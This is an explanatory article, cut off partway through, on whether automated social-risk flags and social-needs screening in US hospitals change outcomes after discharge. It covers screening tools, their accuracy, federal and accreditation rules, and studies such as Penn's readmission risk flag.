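# Do automated social-risk flags in hospitals change what happens after discharge?

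## How a social-risk flag is meant to change a discharge

A social-risk flag is a mark, alert or score that software places in a patient's hospital record to draw staff attention to a circumstance that makes poor health more likely, such as a threatened eviction, a lack of food or a violent partner. Researchers call such a circumstance a social risk, whether or not the patient wants help with it. The practical problem itself, such as the missing food or the unsafe home, is a health-related social need, or social need. These flags are a form of clinical decision support, software that gives staff information or advice about a particular patient when they are making a decision.

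Hospitals use social-risk flags in the hope that staff who learn of a problem early enough will plan the discharge around it. A patient who goes home with insulin but no refrigerator, or with a clinic appointment but no way to get there, may soon return to the hospital. A return as an inpatient within a set time, usually 30 days, counts as a readmission. Nearly all the published experience is American. *Integration of Screening and Referral Tools for Social Determinants of Health* (Chishtie, Tea and colleagues, 2025) found 43 studies of social and lifestyle screening inside Epic, a widely used electronic record system. All 43 came from the United States, and only two were randomized.

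### Who plans a discharge

A physician decides when a patient is well enough to leave and signs the discharge order. The bedside nurse goes over medicines and warning signs with the patient. A case manager, often a nurse by training, arranges equipment, insurance approval and post-acute care (home nursing, rehabilitation or a stay in a skilled nursing facility). A social worker handles problems with housing, money, family conflict and safety.

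Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a hospital must identify early in the stay which patients are likely to come to harm after discharge without adequate planning, and must evaluate what services they will need. The evaluation covers both medical and community services, and staff must establish whether those services are available and whether the patient has access to them. A registered nurse, a social worker or another qualified person must write the discharge plan or supervise its writing. A flag is one way to identify at-risk patients early, but the rules don't require software for any of these steps.

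Teams often settle the details at daily rounds. *The Impact of Patient-Centered, Structured Interdisciplinary Bedside Rounds on Medical Staff Satisfaction* studied staff at a 300-bed community hospital in Virginia, including physicians, nurses, case managers, social workers, physical therapy staff and pharmacists. Social workers do not attend rounds everywhere. *Impact of Discharge Rounds on Patient Flow and Hospital Outcomes*, a review, reports that units with many homeless patients or many patients with substance use disorders benefited from having a social worker in the room. An on-call social worker did equally well on units with fewer such problems, but there someone has to call the social worker before they can act on a flag.

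### Three kinds of flag

The simplest flag comes from a rule applied to the patient's own answers. A nurse or outreach worker asks a fixed question, or the patient answers it on a tablet, and certain answers add a flag to the record. Epic's alerts for this purpose are called Best Practice Advisories, and Chishtie and colleagues found them among the functions that hospitals and clinics used most. The rule is easy to inspect because anyone can look up which answer triggered the flag, but it misses patients who were not asked or preferred not to answer.

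A predictive model is a statistical or machine-learning formula that estimates the chance of a future event from data already in the record, so staff don't need to interview the patient. These data include age, diagnoses, earlier admissions, missed appointments, and sometimes the poverty rate around the home address. Developers take thousands of past discharges, mark which ones ended in readmission, and find the weights that best separate the two groups. In logistic regression, a common form, the software multiplies each item by its weight, adds the results and a constant into a total *z*, and converts that total into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The hospital then picks a cut-off and flags everyone above it. The weakness for discharge planning is that the probability doesn't show why a patient is at risk. A social worker who sees a score of 0.31 can't tell from it whether the patient has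 lost an apartment or has a failing kidney.

Some software searches free-text clinical notes for signs of social risk, such as a remark that the patient has been sleeping in a car. Older programs match words and phrases, then try to discard false matches like "denies homelessness" or a sentence about the patient's brother. Newer ones use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Both kinds can find a problem only if someone has learned of it and written it down, and an old note can keep triggering a flag for years after the problem is solved.

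### What the questions ask and how they score

The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) wrote the *Accountable Health Communities Health-Related Social Needs Screening Tool* for a national experiment that ran from 2017 to 2023. Its ten core questions cover housing, food, transportation, utilities and safety. The first is "What is your living situation today?" Patients screen positive if they have a place to live but worry about losing it, or if they are staying in a shelter, a hotel, a car or someone else's home. Another question lists problems in the home, such as pests, mold and lack of heat. CMS counts a positive answer to either question as a need in the "living situation" domain, according to *A Guide to Using the Accountable Health Communities Health-Related Social Needs Screening Tool* (2022). A tenant with ants at home and a man who sleeps in a bus station can therefore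 carry the same flag, unless the hospital keeps the underlying answers visible.

The two food questions are the Hunger Vital Sign, a short screen that many hospitals use on its own. Patients say how often in the past 12 months (often, sometimes or never) they worried that "your food would run out before you got money to buy more", and how often the food they bought "just didn't last" and they could not afford more. Answering "often" or "sometimes" to either question is a positive result. *Food Insecurity Screening in High-Income Countries, Tool Validity, and Implementation*, a review of such tools, reports that versions with yes-or-no answers caught 76% of cases, compared with 94% for versions with the three answer choices.

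To screen for violence, the CMS tool uses an existing set of four questions called HITS (hurt, insult, threaten, scream). The first is "How often does anyone, including family and friends, physically hurt you?" and the others follow the same form. Each answer scores from 1 point (never) to 5 (frequently), so totals run from 4 to 20, and 11 or more signals danger. A patient whom someone hurts frequently but never insults, threatens or screams at would score 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8, which is below the threshold. That pattern is probably uncommon, but staff would miss it if the hospital showed them only the total. CMS advises checking immediately how urgent any safety need is, and leaves scores of 5 to 10 to each organization's usual process.

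Who asks about social needs, and when, can affect the answers more than the wording does. At Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago, nurses asked about six needs during the admission assessment, recorded the answers, and called the unit's social worker if the patient wanted help. O'Leary, Pollack and colleagues (2025), in *Hospitalized patients' health‐related social needs*, had a research coordinator ask 413 of the same patients the same questions on their second or third day. The nurses recorded a housing need in 6.8% of patients and a food need in 9.0%, while the coordinator recorded 12.6% and 16.5%. The results agreed much more closely when the coordinator used both the hospital's form and the CMS form. The difference between nurses and coordinator could reflect the interviewer or the timing, since patients may have felt better by the second day. The study also excluded 628 patients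 who had completed the research interview but had no hospital screening on record for that stay, a larger gap than any underreporting to nurses. Privacy may also help patients disclose needs. In primary care, the nonrandomized study *Universal Screening in Primary Care Practices by Self-administered Tablet vs Nursing Staff* found that tablets identified more than twice as many patients with concerns that could need immediate attention as questions asked aloud.

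### How accurate a flag is

Studies of these flags often report sensitivity and positive predictive value. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the problem, or the later event, whom the flag identifies. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who turn out to have the problem or event. Lowering the cut-off for a flag raises sensitivity and usually lowers positive predictive value, so staff miss fewer patients but follow up more false alarms.

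The share of flagged families who have a problem depends on how common the problem is, as the Hunger Vital Sign shows. *Development and Validity of a 2-Item Screen* (Hager, Quigg and colleagues, 2010) compared it with a full 18-question federal survey in 30,098 low-income families with young children, 23% of them food insecure. The screen's sensitivity was 97%, and it correctly cleared 83% of the families who had enough food. Out of 100 such families, it would flag 22 of the 23 who were food insecure and 13 of the 77 who were not, so about 63% of flagged families would have the problem (the positive predictive value). If only 10 families in 100 were food insecure, the same questions would have a positive predictive value of about 39%.

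Merchant, McLean and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy of the Hunger Vital Sign screener for food insecurity*, gave the screener's two questions to 171 pregnant patients in a private online survey. They found a sensitivity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 94%. For the most severe level of food insecurity, the screener identified all 20 affected patients (100% sensitivity), but 62 patients screened positive, so the predictive value was 32%. Results like these somewhat overstate the screener's accuracy, because its two questions come from the longer questionnaire used to judge it, and patients answered the screener and the questionnaire in one sitting.

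The two-question food insecurity screen looks less sensitive in routine use. Anderson, Chaparro and Whaley (2025), in *Performance of a two-item screening for household food insecurity during WIC services*, studied a federal nutrition program for mothers and young children in Los Angeles County, where staff ask the two questions at enrollment visits. In one sample of 634 families, a separate six-question survey found 197 to be food insecure, and the routine screen had caught 57 of them, a sensitivity of 29%. The two interviews were up to 30 days apart, which may explain some of the gap but is unlikely to explain most of it. Hospitals should not assume that their own admission nurses achieve the 97% sensitivity found in the original validation.

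### From flag to outcome

Even an accurate flag has no effect until people act on it. The patient has to disclose the need, the record has to display the flag, and someone has to read it. Staff then have to make a referral, which is a request for another service to help the patient and doesn't prove that help arrived. The patient has to accept the help, the service has to deliver it, and it has to be the kind of help that changes what happens after discharge. The table uses invented numbers to follow 100 patients with a social need through these steps.

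| Step | Share who pass the step (invented) | Patients remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Patient discloses the need | 50% | 50 |
| Record shows a flag | 90% | 45 |
| Staff read the flag | 80% | 36 |
| Staff make a referral | 75% | 27 |
| Patient accepts help | two-thirds | 18 |
| Service delivers help | half | 9 |
| Help changes the outcome | one-third | 3 |

Although no single step fails badly, only nine patients get help and three fare differently. Because the shares multiply, the effect of improving any step can be calculated. If every flag were displayed and read, the two steps software designers control most, the number of patients who fare differently would rise from three to about four. If there were enough food, housing and transport for every patient who accepted help, it would rise to six.

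Real programs lose people similarly, though most of the counts come from outpatient clinics. *Leveraging Student Volunteers to Connect Patients with Social Risk to Resources* reports that two endocrinology clinics screened 7,771 patients and found 605 with a food need and 212 with a transportation need. Of the patients screened, 151 signed the form that allowed staff to share their details, and 83 went on to a help desk. Arana, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Screening for comprehensive social needs in patients with cancer*, describe a cancer clinic where 36% of 373 patients, or about 134, had a need. Staff successfully referred 25, and 17 of those had their needs resolved. Trochez, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Screening Health-Related Social Needs in Hospitals*, reviewed an emergency department study in which 7% of patients got from screening to a community referral.

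Patients who decline help may still need it. In a Medicaid patient group, *Prevalence of social risk factors and social needs* found at least one social risk on 44.6% of 30,703 questionnaires, but only 35.4% of those included a request for information about help. *Social risks and social needs in a health insurance exchange sample* lists stigma, privacy, mistrust, and doubt that a health system could do anything among the reasons for declining. Some people have also found help elsewhere. A hospital that offers help only to flagged patients will also miss others who want it. In the Medicaid group, 6% of questionnaires without any social risk included a request. Among veterans, *Racial, Ethnic, and Sex Differences in Social Risks and Social Needs Concordance* found that requests for support without a flagged risk were more common among Black men in several domains.

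Some hospitals take fewer steps to get from a flag to help. On one unit at Virginia Commonwealth University's hospital in Richmond, a safety-net hospital (one that treats patients regardless of insurance or ability to pay), outreach workers screened 615 of 1,135 eligible patients and found a need in 45%. *Addressing social risk factors in the inpatient setting* (Chukmaitov, Dahman and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team discussed the answers at daily rounds, with the record displayed on a large screen, and how patients short of food could leave with a week's supply from the hospital's pantry. For housing, the hospital offered a hotline number and a printed guide. Other programs add navigation, in which a worker contacts services with or for the patient and follows up. A flag can also work without a referral if it leads a physician to change the treatment. Arana and colleagues give the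 example of longer gaps between chemotherapy doses for a patient who struggles to get to the clinic.

### What studies count as success

Readmission is the most common measure, partly because hospitals and insurers already record it. It misses patients who get worse or die at home, and hospitals that check only their own records also miss patients readmitted elsewhere. PSNet's *Readmissions and Adverse Events After Discharge* (2019), a federal patient-safety primer, cites a classic study in which nearly 20% of patients suffered an adverse event within three weeks of discharge. Many such harms, including drug reactions, can occur without a readmission. Some readmissions are also good care, as when a navigator notices that a patient is getting worse and sends them back to the hospital.

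Emergency visits reveal some problems that readmissions miss, but they include visits by people who have no other doctor as well as real emergencies, and they leave out patients who stay away. Length of stay is easy to measure but hard to interpret. A shorter stay may mean smooth planning or a patient pushed out early, and a flag that works may lengthen the stay while a social worker finds a bed. Discharge destination, whether home, a nursing facility or a shelter, shows where the patient went on one day, but not whether the arrangement lasted or was what the patient wanted. Death is unambiguous, but it is so rare in most groups that only very large studies can detect a change, and few deaths depend on a single referral.

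"Need resolved" is the measure closest to the flag's purpose. It usually depends on a follow-up call, which tends to miss people without a stable address or phone, and it counts partial help as failure. Its results can also differ from those of the other measures. CMS's *AHC Final Report*, the last evaluation of the Accountable Health Communities experiment, describes lower hospital use among people offered navigation, although a survey about six months after screening had found their needs resolved at much the same rate as in the comparison group. Either measure alone would have given a misleading account of the program. The evaluators suggest that navigators may have helped in ways other than resolving needs, such as by reminding people of appointments.

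### How studies try to establish cause

In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the new service, so the groups should otherwise be alike in ways that matter, and a later difference in outcomes can be attributed to the service. In the randomized part of the CMS experiment, staff had screened everyone, and both groups got a list of community resources for their needs, but only one group was also offered navigation. Because both groups had been screened and given the list, the comparison tests only the offer of navigation and cannot show whether screening or flags help on their own.

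A long chain of steps between a flag and a readmission also means that a trial needs many patients to detect an effect. Suppose, in the invented example, that 25 of the 100 patients would normally return within 30 days and the flag prevents three of those returns. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 25% to 22%, a trial would need about 3,100 patients in each group. If it enrolled every inpatient, and only one in five had a social need, the effect would shrink to 0.6 of a percentage point and the trial would need about 25 times as many patients. A small trial that shows no effect on readmissions may therefore have had little chance of detecting one.

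Hospitals often switch on a flag everywhere at once, which rules out random assignment. Researchers can instead use an interrupted time series, in which they plot the outcome month by month, fit the trend before the change, and look for a jump or a change in slope afterwards. This method accounts for a readmission rate that was already falling, but not for other events in the same month, such as the hiring of two social workers or the start of a pandemic, unless the researchers can also follow similar hospitals that had no flag.

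Regression to the mean also distorts a simple before-and-after comparison of flagged patients. People chosen at an extreme moment tend to return to their usual level without any treatment. The CMS experiment offered navigation to people with at least two emergency visits in the previous year, and many of them would have had fewer visits the next year anyway. Social risks also come and go. In the insurance exchange study, nearly half of the people who reported a risk but wanted no help said three months later that it had gone. A program that had enrolled them and counted resolved needs could have reported all of those cases as successes.

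## Asking every inpatient about five social needs

Medicare, the federal insurance program for Americans aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, pays for so many hospital stays that its reporting rules influence what most US hospitals record. On August 1, 2022, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, adopted two measures of screening for social needs under those rules. *Social Drivers of Health measures for Hospital Inpatient Quality Program (IQR)* (2022), a summary from SIREN, a research network at the University of California, San Francisco, describes them as the agency's first quality measures on social risk. Reporting was voluntary for 2023 and mandatory from 2024. Hospitals could lose money for failing to report, but not for poor results.

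### What the two measures counted

The five needs were those in CMS's screening tool: food, housing, transportation, utilities and personal safety. The Screening for Social Drivers of Health measure was the share of adult inpatients whom staff screened for all five during their stay. The Screen Positive Rate was the percentage of screened patients who had each need, calculated separately for all five. Hospitals left out patients who declined screening, and patients who could not answer and had no guardian or caregiver to answer for them (Quality Reporting Center, *Screening for Social Drivers of Health Measure and the Screen Positive Rate*, 2023).

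Those exclusions could make a hospital's coverage look better than it was. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 adults, of whom 250 decline screening and 150 are too ill to answer and have nobody to answer for them. Nurses ask 570 of the remaining 600 about all five needs and run out of time with the other 30. The hospital reports that it screened 95% of its patients, although 430 of the 1,000 never completed the questions. If 57 of the 570 are short of food, it also reports that 10% of screened patients have that need. Neither figure measures whether those 57 patients got any help with food.

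Neither measure counted referrals or results. The positive rates were also hard to interpret, since a low rate could mean patients were well off or didn't trust the nurse. CMS seems to have regarded the measures as a first step. America's Essential Hospitals, an association of safety-net hospitals, reported that the agency was interested in later measures of whether hospitals connected patients with services.

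### Why CMS removed them

CMS removed both measures in its fiscal 2026 payment rule, which was issued on August 4, 2025, according to eCQI Resource Center's *CMS Issues FY 2026 IPPS/LTCH PPS Final Rule* (2025). The removal applies from the 2024 reporting year, the first compulsory one, according to Quality Reporting Center's *Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program* (2026). Hospitals had therefore spent a year collecting data that never affected what Medicare paid them.

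CMS cited cost as its reason, according to a summary by the American Society of Hematology. ICD10monitor's *Special Bulletin* linked the earlier proposal to a wider policy of reducing administrative burden and compliance costs. CMS also dropped the two measures for psychiatric hospitals (Federal Register, 2025). A rule published on govinfo removed four social-risk items from the patient assessments that rehabilitation facilities complete.

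ICD10monitor's *CMS removes SDoH reporting in OPPS CY 26 Final rule* describes the arguments for and against removing the measures under a parallel rule for outpatient departments, rural emergency hospitals and surgery centers. Supporters of removal complained that data collection took staff away from patients, that different facilities kept asking people the same questions, and that the measures did not show whether anyone had dealt with the problems found. Many opponents wanted CMS to keep the measures, or to pause and refine them. Some proposed voluntary reporting, and others proposed a new measure of connections to community services. CMS replied that it wanted to cut the cost of unnecessary reporting while it looked at alternatives. It invited ideas for measures of well-being and nutrition but had not chosen any.

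Some of these complaints apply less to inpatient care. Surgery centers pointed out that they see patients briefly and often have no social workers. Hospitals, by contrast, must evaluate what their at-risk inpatients will need after discharge. The complaint that the measures ignored results applies in every setting, but it is at least as good a reason to adopt a better measure as to have none.

### What hospitals must do in late 2026

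Medicare no longer requires hospitals to report social-needs screening, but most hospitals still have to do some screening. The Joint Commission, a private body, accredits more than 80% of US hospitals and health systems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission to cut more than 700 hospital standards in accreditation overhaul*. The Commission's earlier standards required hospitals to assess social needs, and it kept that requirement in the overhaul. Its *National Performance Goals* (2025), in force since January 2026, require hospitals to assess patients' social needs, give them information about community resources and support services, and document that they do so.

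This standard requires less screening than the federal measures but slightly more help. Each hospital decides which needs to ask about. The standard's examples include transportation, food, housing, literacy and trouble paying medical bills, but not violence or utilities. Hospitals must hand out information, though a printed list of phone numbers would presumably be enough. They may assess only a representative sample of their patients. Managers can use a sample to estimate how many patients lack food and to plan a pantry, but patients outside the sample are not asked about their needs and so cannot be flagged.

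### What hospitals found when they asked

There is little research on screening whole wards of adults. *Evidence gaps among systematic reviews* describes one review that found eight studies, the largest with about 1,400 patients.

In *Screening for Health-Related Social Needs Among Inpatient Adults*, Carter, Rehman and colleagues (2025) screened 155 patients on one internal medicine unit at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston and shared the answers with care teams at daily rounds. They report that 62% had at least one need, most often transportation or food. Fifty-five patients with a need got a social work referral, and the discharge summary mentioned the need in 22 cases. Doctors who see patients after discharge rely on that summary, and most would not have learned of the need from it. Carter and colleagues blame limited links between the screening data and the hospital record, the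 lack of a standard referral procedure, and inconsistent communication as staff rotated.

The paper's figures conflict. It reports that 62% of 155 patients had a need, which is 96 people. But it also gives the 55 referrals as 67% of patients with a need and the 22 discharge summaries as 27%, and both percentages imply 82 people. The 19.5% readmission rate for patients with a need also fits 16 of 82, while no whole number of patients out of 96 produces it. If 82 is right, 53% of the patients had a need, and if 96 is right, staff referred 57% of those with a need.

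Carter and colleagues also report that patients who saw a social worker had fewer readmissions (16% against 19%, p = 0.003). A p value of 0.003 means that chance alone would produce a difference this large only three times in a thousand. But in a group this small, three percentage points is about two patients, and a standard test gives a p value above 0.6. A three-point gap would need nearly 3,000 patients in each group to reach 0.003. The published test also has two degrees of freedom, while a comparison of two groups on a yes-or-no outcome has one, so the p value may come from a different comparison. The pilot provides useful evidence about referrals, but no evidence that they prevented readmissions.

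A project at Penn State's medical center in Hershey found a stronger link between needs and readmission. Kliewer and McGillen (2024), in *Inpatient screening for social determinants of health*, asked 80 patients the 21 questions in PRAPARE, a tool developed for community health centers. The text reports that 40 had a need, although the abstract's 43.7% would be 35. Within 30 days of discharge, 17 of the 40 patients with a need had returned, compared with 6 of the 40 without. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, but illness could explain it, because the analysis did not adjust for how sick people were. Severe lung disease, for example, can make someone lose a job and then an apartment, and it can also put them back in the hospital. The project coordinator wrote the answers on paper, and the project tested no new help, so it can't show what would happen if staff acted on the answers.

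Children's of Alabama, a hospital in Birmingham, has something much closer to an automated flag. Nurses ask the two Hunger Vital Sign questions at admission, and a positive answer triggers an automated social work consult. The family gets food during the stay, a box of food at discharge, and advice on food banks and federal benefits. Molina, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Food insecurity and hospital resource utilization*, analyzed 31,553 stays and found that 13.4% of food-insecure children returned as inpatients within 30 days, against 12.6% of food-secure children, a difference that chance could easily explain. The food may have helped keep the rate down, as they suggest, but every family with a positive screen was eligible for it, so there was no similar group without it for comparison.

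The emergency department at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles set a response for each level of social risk. In *Emergency Department Comprehensive Social Risk Screening and Resource Referral Program*, Stillman, Dahut and colleagues (2025) describe how research staff asked 1,473 patients 19 questions, which took about five minutes per patient. For moderate risks, patients received a list of local services by text, email or printout, and many high risks led to a social worker referral. About 73% of patients had at least one risk, but the questions covered depression and loneliness as well as food and housing, so that figure doesn't show how many had one of the five federal needs.

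All 16 patients who reported violence from a partner saw a social worker before discharge. For high-risk answers about money, food or access to care, staff made the connection in 257 of 318 cases. The fixed rules and the extra staff at the bedside may partly explain why the rate was higher than in Boston. Stillman and colleagues had not yet followed patients after discharge, so a "successful" referral to a local service meant only that the patient had received its details.

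### Whether the referral solved the problem

*Impact of an Inpatient Social Needs Screening Program* (2024) describes a children's hospital's telephone survey of 219 families who had left with at least one referral. The families answered between a month and a year after the hospital's intervention. Of the 515 referrals staff had made for them, 200 led to contact with a service and 120 (23%) resolved the need.

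The most common reason referrals failed was that the family did not remember them, which accounted for 141 of the 315 failures. Parents have a lot to think about on the day their sick child leaves the hospital, and an inexpensive reminder a week later might save some of those referrals. The true success rate may be lower than 23%, because four in ten referred families did not complete the survey, and families who are hard to reach by phone are probably hard for a food bank to reach too.

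It is harder to show that resolving a social need changes a patient's health. In an article for emergency physicians, the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP, 2026) says the published evidence was long inconclusive, though it considers recent studies better.

In *Screening for and addressing social determinants of health at transitions of care*, Winter, Mauer and colleagues (2026) added social questions to the contacts that staff at a large urban health system have with patients as they move from hospital to home. They examined 5,942 contacts and found a problem in 32%. Most of those patients had trouble understanding medical information (health literacy), which is not one of the five federal needs. The readmission rate was 11.7% in the year before the change and 9.8% in the year after.

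The fall is encouraging, but it comes from a simple before-and-after comparison, and screening and referral are unlikely to have caused all of it. If the new help benefited only the third of patients with a problem, their readmission rate would have had to fall by about six percentage points, or roughly half, to lower the overall rate by 1.9 points.

In *Collecting and using social needs data in health settings*, Smithman, Ogundele and colleagues (2025) reviewed 35 studies, 32 of them American, in which health services collected data on social needs and acted on them. They write in the abstract that "most" studies found fewer emergency visits and hospitalizations, but the counts are 13 and 14 out of 35. Some studies did not measure both outcomes, so the share that found a reduction could be higher among those that measured each one, but the result is still weaker than the abstract suggests.

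Individual studies in the review had conflicting results. In Philadelphia, six months of support from community health workers reduced the odds of a 30-day readmission by about 70%, though the margin of error was wide. At Northwestern Memorial Hospital, patients in a program for the frequently hospitalized had more 30-day readmissions over six months than the control group (a rate of 1.3 versus 0.8). Both groups had fewer readmissions than in the six months before they enrolled, so without the control group, regression to the mean would have made the program look successful.

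It can even be unclear whether a change is an improvement. In a South Carolina health system, software automatically sent social referrals based on patients' recorded answers, and patients with more referrals made fewer primary care visits. They may have needed fewer visits, or they may have given up on their doctors.

Smithman and colleagues left out studies in which nobody acted on the answers, and none of the 35 studies they included covered a whole health system. Their review therefore can't show what asking every inpatient achieves, the practice the federal measures promoted.

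### Who is missing from the answers

Patients without a completed screen differ systematically from other patients. At Children's of Alabama, families missed or refused the food questions in 18% of stays, and those stays were 73% longer than the stays of food-secure children after adjustment for age, insurance and other background factors. Severe illness is the most likely explanation, since a longer stay gives nurses more chances to ask, but Molina and colleagues had no intensive care data to test this. At Cedars-Sinai, staff ruled out 2,600 of the 4,277 patients they considered, most often because the patient was in distress, was agitated or looked too ill.

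Poverty can also keep people from answering. *Non-response Bias in Social Risk Factor Screening Among Adult Emergency Department Patients* used earlier clinical notes to compare patients who completed a questionnaire with those who did not. About 60% of the patients approached completed it. Those whose notes already mentioned money problems were about 22 percentage points less likely to complete it, with a range of uncertainty from 4 to 41 points. Under the federal rules, a hospital would have excluded from its calculation the patients who opted out.

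Some hospitals bias their data in the opposite direction by asking only patients who already seem to be in trouble. *Leveraging Innovative Electronic Health Record Data to Characterize Social Determinants of Health* reports that 78% of 2,672 cancer survivors had no answers to the PRAPARE questions because staff asked only those referred to social work. In *Redesigning Care of Hospitalized Young Adults With Chronic Childhood-Onset Disease*, fewer than half of the patients had a completed screen, and 62% of those who did had been in the hospital before, compared with 37% of the rest. Studies that include only patients with completed questionnaires, such as *Social drivers of health and perioperative outcomes* (2026), which covered surgical patients, can't show how the others fared.

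Some patients answer the questions but don't disclose their needs. Only about 3% of the Alabama stays with a completed screen had a positive answer, while statewide estimates of food insecurity are around 20%. Molina and colleagues list possible reasons, including the stress of arriving with a sick child, nurses' discomfort with the questions, and stigma. They hope to let families answer privately on a device. At Cedars-Sinai, 1% of patients reported violence from a partner, and Stillman and colleagues could not tell whether violence was that rare or patients were hiding it.

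Others disclose a need and then turn down help. In the Cedars-Sinai program, patients declined a social worker visit that the rules called for in about one in five of the high-risk cases involving money, food, access to care, depression, alcohol or drugs. Refusals accounted for all the missed visits. Patients have the right to refuse, and a hospital that counts every refusal as a failure will be tempted to press them to accept.

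Hospital staff can also overlook an answer that a patient has already given. In *An examination of the availability and characteristics of social needs data*, Hatef, Kitchen and colleagues (2026) found that staff at Johns Hopkins Medicine documented social needs inconsistently across different parts of the electronic record. A social worker who checks one part may miss what a nurse entered in another.

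### Asking without being able to help

Some staff think it is wrong to ask about problems the hospital can do nothing about. In *Under Pressure and Underrecognized*, Habrat, Nelson and Nelson (2026) reviewed research on the social workers and case managers who do much of this work. They describe burnout and moral distress, which is the strain of knowing what a patient needs and being unable to provide it. Both got worse when staff kept finding needs they had no reliable way to meet. The review concludes that screening is spreading faster than the workforce can respond.

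A patient who tells a nurse that her children go hungry takes a risk, and she may be less frank next time if all she gets is a photocopied list of phone numbers. At the Cedars-Sinai pace of five minutes a patient, a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year would also spend about 1,700 hours asking questions, close to a full-time job. A worker could instead spend those hours helping patients whose problems staff already know about.

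The case for asking anyway is that a need nobody has asked about still affects the patient, while staff plan the discharge as if it did not exist. TechTarget's *Can SDOH screening perform better than the SVI and ADI?* reports on a study in which two widely used indexes of neighborhood disadvantage did not reliably predict the needs individual patients reported, so a patient's address is a poor substitute for asking. A patient who mentions one problem may also have others. On the Richmond unit, Chukmaitov and colleagues asked about three needs and found that two-thirds of patients with any need had at least two.

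Counting needs can also help create the missing services. After finding so much depression, the Cedars-Sinai emergency department planned to expand its psychiatric social work. Even without an outside service, a doctor can sometimes adjust the treatment.

Both sides have a point. The distress of staff is well described, but the harm to patients from questions that lead to no help is a reasonable fear with little evidence behind it. The benefit to patients depends on what the hospital can offer. Asking about food makes sense if the hospital has a pantry, as the one in Richmond did. A detailed housing questionnaire is harder to justify in a hospital that can only give patients a hotline number, unless staff are using the answers to argue for more services.

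Low disclosure complicates the claim that screening makes needs visible. If food insecurity were as common among the Alabama patients as it is statewide, about 5,150 of the screened stays would have involved a food-insecure family, but the nurses recorded 824. The records for the other 4,300 or so would show a negative screen. A social worker who might have asked about food if the record were blank would then have a reason not to.

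## Three automated discharge flags from the University of Pennsylvania

A hospital can also use automated tools to look for patients who are likely to struggle after discharge, without asking them about food or housing. Teams at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) tested three such tools in the 2010s. The readmission risk flag warned staff that a patient might come back but didn't recommend what to do. The Discharge Decision Support System (D2S2) identified patients who needed post-acute care. The Discharge Referral Expert System for Care Transitions (DIRECT) also recommended where patients should get that care.

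| Tool | What staff received | What it used | How Penn tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission risk flag | A mark beside the patient's name | Number of admissions in the past year | Monthly readmission rates at three hospitals, before and after |
| D2S2 | An alert that the patient needed post-acute care | Six items that nurses collected at admission | Six units before and after, with 76 comparison units |
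| DIRECT | Advice on whether to refer, and whether to home care or a facility | Physical function, cognition, caregiver, home, illnesses and past admissions | Two hospitals, before and after |

### A mark beside the patient's name

In September 2011, Penn's three hospitals, which together had about 70,000 admissions a year, switched on a flag for anyone with at least two inpatient admissions in the previous 12 months. It appeared on the patient lists that physicians, nurses, pharmacists and social workers used, and they could double-click it to see the patient's recent stays and emergency visits. The health system asked pharmacists to check flagged patients' medicines before discharge and social workers to arrange any available home services.

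Baillie, VanZandbergen and colleagues (2013), in *The Readmission Risk Flag*, explain why the rule was simple. Their review of earlier research had linked readmission to living alone and type of insurance, among other things. But only earlier admissions, emergency visits and readmissions were both accurate predictors and available in Penn's records at admission. The flag therefore contained no social information, and it could reflect a problem such as eviction or hunger only if that problem had already led to two hospital admissions.

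The team tried 30 versions of the rule on two years of past discharges. A threshold of one earlier admission would have caught 60% of readmissions, but it would have flagged 36% of all patients, too many for social workers to prioritize. A threshold of three would have flagged only 11% of patients and caught 28% of readmissions. The team chose two as a compromise. In the year after launch, the rule flagged 18% of patients. It caught 39% of readmissions (its sensitivity), and 30% of the patients it flagged were readmitted (its positive predictive value). Its C statistic was 0.61. The C statistic is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who is readmitted above one who isn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

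Readmissions averaged 14.4% in the 24 months before the flag and 15.1% in the 12 months after it. The flag probably did no harm, because the rate had already been climbing by about 0.03 of a percentage point a month. Over the 18 months between the midpoints of the two periods, that climb accounts for most of the difference. The interrupted time series showed no jump at launch and no change in slope for the health system as a whole. Unplanned readmissions within seven days didn't change either. A rising trend leveled off at one hospital (p = 0.048), but with so many comparisons, chance alone can easily produce one result like that.

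### What the flag could have achieved in 1,000 admissions

Even a well-used flag of this kind could not have changed the overall readmission rate much. Out of 1,000 admissions in the year after launch, about 151 were followed by a readmission. The flag marked about 180 of the 1,000, and about 54 of those were followed by a readmission. If every flagged patient had received extra help, and that help had prevented a fifth of their readmissions, there would have been about 11 fewer readmissions and the overall rate would have fallen from 15.1% to about 14.0%. A fifth is a fair guess for a good program, since *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* cites an earlier pooled analysis in which the average reduction was 18%.

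The other 97 or so readmissions were among patients without a flag. Even if help had prevented every readmission among flagged patients, the readmission rate would still have been nearly 10%.

The study would probably have detected a sudden fall of one point. The published estimate for the month of launch is a rise of 0.34 points, and its p value implies a plausible range from a fall of about 0.3 to a rise of about 1.0. The slope estimate is too uncertain to rule out a gradual fall that reached one point by the end of the year.

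Baillie and colleagues offer four explanations for the lack of effect. The rule's predictions may have been too poor to identify the right patients or to change what staff did. The rule may have identified patients whose readmissions nobody could have prevented. Staff may not yet have used the flag routinely. Or knowing the risk may not help without other changes, such as better patient education and communication at discharge, which the health system had planned but perhaps not fully carried out. If either of the last two explanations was right, they expected readmissions to fall over time.

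The researchers never formally measured how staff used the flag, so their data can't show which explanation is right. They had heard that pharmacists used it to decide whom to teach about medicines first, social workers to press for more services, and patient navigators to choose whom to phone. If all of that had become routine, the estimated gain would be about one point. A larger gain would have required a rule that predicted more of the readmissions or help that prevented more of them.

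### D2S2 and a very large fall in readmissions

Kathryn Bowles, a professor of nursing at Penn, led the work on D2S2, software that helped staff decide whether to refer a patient to post-acute care. Nurses collected six items of information at admission, and the software alerted discharge planners when the answers suggested that the patient needed such care. This decision is narrower than the one staff face after a warning that a patient may return, when they have to work out what to do about it.

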